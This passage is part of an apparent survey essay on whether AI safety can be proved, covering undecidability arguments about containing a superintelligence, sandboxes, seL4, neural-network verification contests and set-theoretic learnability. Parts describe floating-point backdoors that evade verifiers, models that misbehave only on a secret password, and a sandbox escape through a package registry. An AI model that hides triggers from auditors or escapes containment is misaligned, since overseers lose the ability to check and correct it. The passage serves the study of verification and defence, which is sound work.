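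Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program, that its input can contain any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. The argument then applies even to a single program R, because the undecidable questions are about R's infinitely many possible inputs. Replying that one system can't be undecidable is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

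There are two better replies. First, Alfonseca and colleagues count a superintelligence as contained only if the control strategy allows every harmless run. A guard that blocks all harmful runs and some harmless ones doesn't meet this definition, so the proof doesn't rule it out, and most people would be happy with it. Second, the proof assumes that the program can call HarmHumans() whenever it reaches that line, but a sandbox is meant to remove such operations.

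Kang and Kim point out that a sandbox doesn't remove the problem. A sandbox is a monitor that blocks forbidden steps, and it works only if every way out goes through it. That condition is again a claim about all cases, and it was false in the Hugging Face incident because of the package registry. Still, it is a claim about one monitor, which engineers can keep simple, and not about whatever the AI inside might do.

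Alfonseca and colleagues considered limiting the analysis to classes of programs that people know how to verify. They rejected the idea because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any program. But the counter that never reaches 7 can also be written in such a language, and its proof is three lines long. Undecidability applies to the set of all programs in the language, and many individual programs in that set are easy to verify.

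### One program instead of all programs

Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but developers need a proof about only the program they deploy, and they can choose which program that is. This is the main reply to all the impossibility arguments. Kang and Kim, who otherwise stress the limits, likewise argue that people should design a system containing an AI agent to be provably safe from the start, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

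A program can even be unpredictable in general and still have a provable safety property. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Suppose that is right, and consider an interpreter that runs any code its user types in and adds 2 to a counter after each step. No algorithm can determine, for all possible code, whether the interpreter will ever finish, but the same proof as before shows that the counter never reaches 7. A good sandbox similarly runs arbitrary code inside and enforces a simple rule at the boundary.

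Developers can also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof. Many compilers check types this way, and they reject some programs that would have run without problems. The theorem implies that a checker that always answers and never approves an unsafe program must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, a table of exceptions could correct its answers, as in Poonen's argument, and the corrected checker would decide safety for all programs. These rejections are tolerable if programmers can rewrite a rejected program in a form that the checker accepts, as they do every day with compilers.

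The reply is less comforting for neural networks. The person who writes a sorting routine knows why it works and can turn that knowledge into an invariant. Training a large network produces billions of numbers, and nobody chose any of them with a proof in mind. Choosing a program that has a proof is therefore practical for the sandbox, the access controls and perhaps some small networks. Nobody knows how to do it for "this language model never gives dangerous advice", because we lack a specification and a workable method of proof. Neither problem is a consequence of Turing's theorem, and a cleverer method could help with both.

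### Better search for exploits

Kang and Kim prove, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that even a very capable AI can't make up for the lack of a decision procedure by being extremely good at finding exploits. In their model, a "proposer" suggests inputs that might break program P, and a checker runs P on each one. After a budget of b(P) attempts, the search stops and reports either an exploit or "none found". The proposer can be any program that always produces a suggestion, including a model trained on every exploit ever written.

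Every exploit the search reports is real, because the checker ran it. But if the set of unsafe programs is undecidable, the search reports "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. The same table argument proves this.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that the search fails on infinitely many programs, not how often it fails on programs that people actually use. All the failures could involve artificial programs, such as ones that wait until just after the budget runs out and then escape. Kang and Kim agree that a better proposer finds more of the exploits that exist within a given budget. Their theorem is therefore compatible with AI testers that find nearly every exploit in real software, but it rules out treating a search that finds no exploits as a proof of safety.

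The same limit applies to a search for safety proofs, which will also stop without finding a proof for infinitely many statements that have one. But a proof covers every input, which seems a good reason to use capable AI to find proofs as well as bugs.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, another unreviewed preprint, claims that no verifier can have all of the following properties:

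- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- completeness: it never rejects an aligned one;
- tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

She gives two theorems. The first is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem. The theorem also covers ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For these it follows from complexity results, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm).

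By the second theorem, a verifier that is sound and tractable can't be complete. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, Agarwal argues, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may behave identically on all of them. Her example is a family of very simple systems with inputs between 0 and 1:

f_θ(x) = 1 if x > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A system counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. The aligned system with θ = 0.04 and the misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tries no input in that range can't distinguish them.

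The weak step in the proof is the assumption that the verifier "tries" inputs. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and she measures its running time by the size of θ. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without trying any inputs. Her proof replaces it, without acknowledgment, with a verifier that can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Even that weaker verifier does well on the example, because it can choose to try x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. The only aligned system it wrongly rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05.

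The trilemma still holds, because the first theorem is enough to prove it. But the claim that there are two independent barriers, each of which would remain without the other, does not hold. Agarwal argues that the limit on queries would still apply if P = NP. In that case, though, a verifier that can read the network's weights would have a fast way to check the properties in her first theorem and wouldn't need queries.

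Her second theorem does describe a real problem for outside auditors, who can often access a model only through its public interface. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password, an auditor who never tries the password can't tell the model from a harmless one.

Agarwal also ran an experiment in which she trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. She then applied interval bound propagation, which uses the weights to calculate a range that the output can't leave. This method certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the original but nothing larger. She takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but that seems wrong. The method uses the weights and covers infinitely many inputs at once, so it isn't the kind of verifier in her second theorem. It failed on larger squares because its ranges are rough. The 32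 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a laptop could check the whole square exactly. The property may also be false, because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no program can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building only systems guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a program can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply a "judge" function to each output, so its safety is decidable. This check is impractical, however, because a prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

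Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge on each output as the network produces it, and to replace any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, so nobody has to verify the network. They acknowledge that writing the judge is still difficult, because it requires solving the problem of specification.

An AI agent is harder, because it runs a model in a loop and may never stop. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they suggest a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. They claim that guaranteed halting makes the system's other properties decidable, and would like the check to take something like 2⁸⁰ steps. (That is still a lot. A million computers that each performed a billion steps a second would need about 38 years.)

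Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. For any program e, we can write a program that reads a number x, simulates e for x steps and misbehaves if e has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when e never halts. A procedure that decided safety for all programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem. Safety does become decidable for these programs if the designer also limits the size of the inputs, as Melo and colleagues do in their network example.

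Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that also lacks peer review, bases a different objection on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem states that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard logic of mathematics, in which "for all" ranges over individual objects and not over sets of them. So even if people can check safety on each finite machine separately, no program can determine, for every possible specification, whether it holds on all finite machines.

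Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to checking one machine of a known size, which is what Melo and colleagues want to do. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this problem is decidable. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving a particular specification for machines of every size. For example, Lamport's proof about the message buffer holds for any capacity b.

In the same preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that a theory for reasoning about advanced AI must contain Peano arithmetic, and mistakenly rejects first-order logic as too weak because it "does not contain PA". Peano arithmetic is itself a first-order theory, as is ZFC. He seems to be thinking of how no first-order theory describes the whole numbers uniquely, since other structures always satisfy the same axioms. Peano arithmetic can still prove that the counter avoids 7. His conclusion that every suitable theory is incomplete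 is nevertheless right, because it follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita says a check of one fixed system isn't enough because an advanced AI might rewrite its own code. He models this with a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Let P be the set of acceptable functions. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every x, whether

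φₓ ∈ P ⇔ φ_Φ(x) ∈ P,

that is, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this new property. It assumes, among other things, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

He concludes from this that even if we already know that x is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. That doesn't follow, because the only difficulty may be finding out whether x is safe. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ replaces it with one that answers only for the input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that only ever prints "no" is always right. His conclusion is true for some other choices of Φ.

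He also concludes that, in general, only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified to stay safe. The counter becomes a counterexample if it rewrites itself after every step, so that it adds 2, then 4, then 6 and so on. Each version computes something new, but each adds an even number to an even value, so one short proof covers all future versions. Designers choose the rule for updates, and they could require every successor to come with a safety proof. Whether a system can trust proofs about its own successors is a separate problem, which involves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

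Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help either, because a weak supervisor observes only a limited part of the other system's behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere, while a strong one needs a supervisor itself. This is somewhat persuasive against methods that judge an AI only by its outputs. But he assumes, as Agarwal does in her second theorem, that a verifier can only observe behaviour on finitely many inputs. A proof checker instead checks a proof, and a valid proof covers every input in the model. The 300-line Metamath checker is far less capable than the AI systems whose proofs it could check.

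### Compliance and complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also an unreviewed preprint, argues that some safe behaviour is too complex to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because there is no much shorter way to produce them than to list them. Hasan encodes one episode of an AI's behaviour as a string x, which records the input, the output and the policy that the output should comply with. He proves that for any sound theory T, once n is large enough, T can't prove any statement of the form

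"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

To see why, suppose T did prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n. A short program could go through T's proofs one by one until it found a proof that K(x) > n for some x, and then print that x. The program needs to contain only a description of T and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. So K(x) would be at most c + O(log n) for some constant c that depends on T. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

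The proof is correct and is essentially Gregory Chaitin's argument from 1974. It shows that T can't prove that x is complex. But Hasan then concludes that no theory can certify all the compliant episodes of high complexity, which is a different claim. Suppose the input is a million random digits, the policy requires an even output, and the system outputs 4. Anyone can check that 4 is even, and that check proves that the episode complies, even though T can't prove that the digits are random. In general, if a program can check compliance, a record of its run can serve as a proof. Hasan's recommendation that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output also depends on such proofs existing.

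### The cost of verifying a neural network

Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to today's language models. As Agarwal notes, they have a fixed context window, which limits how much text they can process at once, and they calculate with finite precision, so they can't carry out every possible computation. The obstacle to verifying them is the time it takes.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output, where linear inequalities describe both the region and the forbidden outputs. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether a forbidden output is possible. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations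 of on and off units to check.

Clever algorithms can skip most of the combinations, but none is likely to be fast on every network, because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. If x and y are each 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) computes "and", since it is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − x computes "not". A network can combine these operations to encode any logical formula, with some extra units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. The network can then output 1 exactly when the formula can be true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would prove that P = NP.

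Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, another preprint, claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete even when some error is acceptable. This means that a single bad input is easy to check, but there may be no short proof that no bad input exists. Yao concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. That conclusion is much too strong, because results of this kind concern the hardest cases in a class of networks and don't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Engineers have used solvers to verify properties of small real networks.

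Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for networks that replace ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) or tanh. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether one still exists when the statements can also contain the exponential function eˣ, and the question remains open. Omri Isac and colleagues showed in 2023 that the decidability of verifying sigmoid and tanh networks depends on the answer. This open problem applies to networks that calculate with exact real numbers. A deployed network runs on a chip that rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Verification is therefore decidable by checking every input, although the search would take far too long to run.

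## What has been proved about real systems, and does it hold once they are deployed?

The most complete proof about software in practical use concerns an operating-system kernel that uses no machine learning. Researchers have also proved narrower claims about neural networks. All these theorems describe a mathematical model of a program, and the machine that runs the program can differ from the model, for example in how it rounds numbers.

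### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the computer's memory and decides which programs may use it. Every other program depends on it, so one bug in the kernel can expose them all. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research centre NICTA, presented a proof about seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of code in the language C. The theorem is

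behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The theorem means that the kernel never does anything its specification doesn't allow. The specification describes what every request to the kernel should do, so the theorem covers much more than one forbidden event. It implies, for example, that the kernel never writes past the end of a memory buffer, an error that attackers commonly exploit to get into other systems.

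The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks all of it. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, so the team expected a second proof of this kind to take about six. Much of the labour went into invariants like "the counter is even", but about lists, page tables and permissions. The team had to show that every kernel operation preserves them. The work also exposed more than a hundred bugs in C code that had already been through some testing.

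Later theorems are closer to what a sandbox needs. By 2013 the team had proved that a program running on a correctly configured seL4 can't change data it has no permission to change, and can't read other programs' secrets through any channel in the model. They had also shown that the machine code for one type of Arm processor does what the C code does, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. Proofs of the original theorem now exist for versions on Arm, x86 and RISC-V, though the stronger theorems don't cover all of them. A proof for kernels running on several cores at once was still in progress in 2025.

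The proofs assume that the hardware works as its manual describes, and the theorem about secrets leaves out timing. This mattered in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that lets one program work out another's secrets by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre didn't refute the theorem, but someone who had read only "proved confidential" would have wrongly expected protection from it.

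There is also some evidence that the assumptions hold well enough to be useful. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers installed seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter and gave professional attackers control of one of the programs on board. The attackers could crash that program but couldn't use it to reach the rest of the system. This was only a test, but it checked assumptions that the proof has to take as given.

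A developer who runs an AI agent on seL4 therefore gets a strong guarantee about the boundary around the agent, but not about what the agent does with the access it has been given.

### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original design used a lookup table of about 2 GB, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks as a compact replacement. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores each of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score.

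In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver they introduced in the same paper as their proof of NP-completeness. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is approaching from 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, at a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with headings and speeds in certain ranges. The property covers infinitely many inputs, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks the team tested it on. Reluplex also found inputs that violate some of the other properties.

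These checks are now routine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2025 competition used 186 of them as test problems and allowed 116 seconds for each.

The theorem guarantees that a network won't give one particular piece of bad advice in one particular situation. To show that the aircraft won't collide, we would also need a model of how both aircraft move and how quickly they respond to advice, and a proof about the whole sequence of advice during an encounter.

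### Pushing bounds through a network

Most of today's leading tools use bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range that each unit can't leave. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) illustrate it with a tiny example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Adding two ReLU units to their example gives this network:

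h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each input can be any number from −1 to 1. Suppose y is the speed of a robot arm, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which Agarwal used. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This proves, with only a few additions, that y never exceeds 4 for any of the infinitely many inputs. But the bound is too high for our specification, because interval arithmetic ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂. h₁ can be 2 only if x₂ = 1, while h₂ can be 2 only if x₂ = −1.

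A tighter method, CROWN, expresses each bound as a formula in the inputs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

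This time x₂ cancels out. The bound is better but still above 2.5, so the tool has to split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound:

- If the first unit is off, y = h₂, which is at most 2.
- If the first is on and the second is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If both are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

So y never exceeds 2, and the network meets the specification. No better bound is possible, because the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give exactly 2.

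To limit the number of cases, tools split only where quickly computed bounds fail. These bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. In some experiments, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds inside the network with interval bounds so that they could divide the work between two graphics processors (GPUs). This shifted the final bounds by between 2.5 and 6 in four-layer networks, and by more than 700 in a six-layer network. All the bounds were still correct, but bounds that are off by several hundred are too loose to be useful.

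### The verification competition

Developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above. In the main track it settled 2,575 tasks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. That year's competition had 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. These are some of the networks:

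| Network | Parameters | What the tool has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Is the classification right throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the network avoid certain bad advice? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label stay the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255? |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Does the label survive small changes to the image? |
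| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to anything from one pixel to all of them? |

The largest network, VGG16, has 18 tasks. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. If only one pixel value can change, the proof covers only a short line segment of possible inputs, however large the network is. The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are tiny, with two or three layers. Their designers simplified them because transformers are hard to verify. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

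GPU memory is one limit on the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Verifying a network built around that layer took nearly 27 GB. By splitting the weights across two GPUs, they obtained a complete proof of one property for the larger CIFAR-100 network, which has only a few million parameters.

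Most of the competition's "proofs" are also just a tool's report that the property holds, without a formal proof that a small checker could verify. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they catch a false report only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They have added tasks to test for false reports, including a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where any report of a proof points to a bug. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

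This matters more now that AI writes some of the tools. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its score is good evidence that it is usually right. If it also produced proofs that a checker could verify, users wouldn't need to rely on its score.

### Proofs from interpretability

Bound propagation doesn't use any knowledge of how a network solves its task. Jason Gross and colleagues tried to use such knowledge in 2024. They trained very small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and proved theorems of the form

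average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

With four positions and 64 possible numbers in each, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the list. A shorter proof has to use what the network has learned to do, which is roughly to give the most attention to the largest number and then copy it. The proof calculates how far the actual weights depart from this description and how many errors the departures could cause.

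The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Descriptions that matched a network's workings more closely gave better bounds. The main difficulty was the small, patternless differences between the weights and the description. A short proof can't examine these differences one by one, so it has to assume they all add up in the worst way.

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that had learned to combine permutations. Their proofs took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks.

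*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies BERT-tiny, a very small language model. It aims to prove that a finding about how the model processes one input also holds in a region around that input. The shape of the region matters. Two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) gave the same results in a small ball of radius 0.002, but different results in a region fitted to real paraphrases. These certificates describe the model's inner workings and don't show that its answers are accurate or safe.

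### How far this is from a frontier language model

The largest open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. Faster hardware and better algorithms will narrow this gap, but what has to be proved is a bigger problem than the size of the network. For image classifiers, researchers have mostly proved that a small change to one input doesn't change the output. A proof that a language model never helps anyone make a pathogen would have to cover every possible conversation, and it would need a mathematical definition of "helps", which doesn't exist.

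The competition's sentence classifiers show how much a proof can leave out even when the task is simple. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units uses 30 of them to classify the sentence. The researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contains all of them in the 30-dimensional space. They proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any wording that falls outside the box.

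The benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. This seems the most realistic use of current methods, and it resembles the use of seL4, in which a small verified component surrounds a large unverified one. But the filter is only as good as its specification, and a box around some paraphrases is a weak specification.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

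The proof about the robot arm treated the inputs as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and have to be rounded. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded back to 2²⁴. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order. Working from left to right, a 32-bit computer finds that

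1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 4

2²⁴ + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

With real numbers, the answer is 4 in both cases.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to efficiently find inputs that broke properties two verifiers had "proved". They searched near the limit of what a verifier could certify, where a tiny error is enough to change the network's answer.

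The same problem affects VNN-COMP, where in 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples to the proofs of the runner-up, NeuralSAT, so its number of wrong answers rose from 5 to 17.

A tolerance can "refute" a true theorem, as the robot arm example shows. There, y never exceeds 2, but if a judge accepts any output within a millionth of a violation, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 counts as a counterexample because it gives y = 2. In 2026 the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample refutes a proof only if it violates the property exactly, when run with one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points,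 but the tools that reported a proof don't lose any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on how the software does its arithmetic.

An attacker can make the difference far larger than a rounding error. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a network that recognises handwritten digits and hid a unit in it that computes a sum like the ones above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or gives wrong answers, as the attacker intends. In one version, the same weights gave an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version depended on the order of addition. On a GPU with the software library PyTorch, the same weights gave an accuracy of 0.11% when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

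Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four types of backdoor:

| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| The precision of the arithmetic | 10 of 10 |
| The order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| The order of addition, harder to detect | 6 of 10 |
| The order of addition, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 |

The last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested. The researchers still count it as evidence against the verifiers, because it could activate in another environment.

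Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but the ranges they compute can still miss the deployed machine's result. In the first of the two sums above, every step is exact, so interval arithmetic that follows the same order gives a range from 4 to 4. This range correctly bounds the real-valued answer but misses the 0 that another computer would produce. Szász and colleagues prove that the range is reliable if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed machine. If the machine may add in any order, a verifier that picks one order will get some sums wrong.

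In fairness, these verifiers were only meant to prove theorems about real numbers, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a unit that adds and subtracts 2²⁴. For a network from an honest developer, a safety margin should usually be enough. The robot arm's speed, for example, stays at or below 2 and its limit is 2.5, a gap much larger than the rounding error. But supporters of provably safe AI want to accept systems from makers they don't trust, including other AIs, so they have to guard against malicious networks.

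Developers can close the gap by fixing the precision and the order of operations on the deployed machine and making the verifier follow both. They could also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. These measures would reduce speed and flexibility, since GPUs are fast partly because they do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run.

### Modelling the physical world

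Critics of provable safety argue that nobody can model the world a computer acts on well enough for a proof to mean much. Unlike a programming language, physics, chemistry and biology don't come with a complete list of rules. Even with perfect rules, a prediction needs the starting conditions, and nobody can measure the state of every cell in a person's body. Physical devices also wear out and people can tamper with them, so a certificate issued at the factory would need regular inspections to back it up.

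Omohundro disputes the first point. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, fits every experiment at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than ten. He concludes that we already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life. Engineers also have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are writing such models in Lean.

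Physicists can't always calculate directly from the laws they know. Calculations that start from quarks are practical only for the lightest atomic nuclei, and an oxygen nucleus, with 16 protons and neutrons, is too heavy. To predict how water freezes, physicists use approximations chosen partly from experiments on water. Defenders answer that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and why it is safe to do so. Critics reply that this is true only for one application at a time, and that engineers add large safety margins because they don't know everything they have left out.

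Both sides are partly right, but a safety proof doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. It only needs a bound. Suppose a delivery robot travels at no more than v = 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least a = 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then at most

v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres.

This holds regardless of how the brakes work at the atomic level, because the proof needs only the two numbers. Engineers can measure both and leave a margin. On ice, the deceleration a might fall to 2, and the robot would need 100 metres to stop. The theorem would still be true but would no longer apply. The robot could check its grip as it drives and slow down when the assumption fails, which is much easier than modelling the whole road.

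This approach works when a few measurable quantities determine whether the bad event happens, but not when the event could happen anywhere and in any way. That can be a problem even in software that controls nothing physical. A programmer can prove that her program never leaks its own password, but it is much harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, even with normal requests. The proof would need a model of every server the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet.

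The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which Kang and Kim describe, happened because the deployed sandbox allowed more than its testers intended.

Omohundro wants to prove that computers, cryptography and other infrastructure can withstand attacks by AI, and to accept designs from an untrusted AI only if they come with a proof. This aim is more modest than some of his critics assume, since he doesn't claim that anyone could prove that something like a human brain will always act safely. The criticism about physics is much weaker against this plan, because engineers can choose infrastructure that is easy to model. But a hostile AI could still build its own equipment somewhere that the proofs don't cover. Omohundro accepts that this is a serious risk, and his long-term answer is for all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would take worldwide agreement and enforcement, which proofs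 can't provide.

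## Can the axioms of set theory decide whether something is learnable?

The proofs about seL4 and the collision-avoidance networks concern programs that already exist. Learning theory offers guarantees, before a system has learned from examples, that it will do well on cases it hasn't seen. For some learning problems, ZFC neither proves nor refutes that a learner with such a guarantee exists. If the same were true of guarantees about real AI systems, whether they hold could depend on which axioms people accept.

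The standard guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives m random examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error must be within ε of the lowest error achievable by any classifier in a given class. The required m may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution.

Under mild technical conditions, a class of yes-or-no classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one.

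### Sizes of infinite sets

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀ (aleph-zero). A set is countable if it is finite or has this size, which means we can put its members in a list. The next size up is ℵ₁, then ℵ₂, and so on. The smallest size above all of these is ℵω.

Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number, so the number of reals, called the continuum, is at least ℵ₁. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that it is exactly ℵ₁. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved between them that this claim is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. ZFC allows the continuum to be ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₁₇ or even larger than ℵω, but not exactly ℵω.

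### Estimating the maximum

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) presented the first learning problem to depend on the size of the continuum in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*; a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They call the problem "estimating the maximum". Suppose a website has a stock of advertisements, each appealing to a certain set of visitors. After seeing a random sample of visitors, the site has to choose the advertisement most likely to appeal to the next one. In general, the learner has a family of sets and a sample from an unknown distribution, and must choose a set whose probability is close to the highest in the family.

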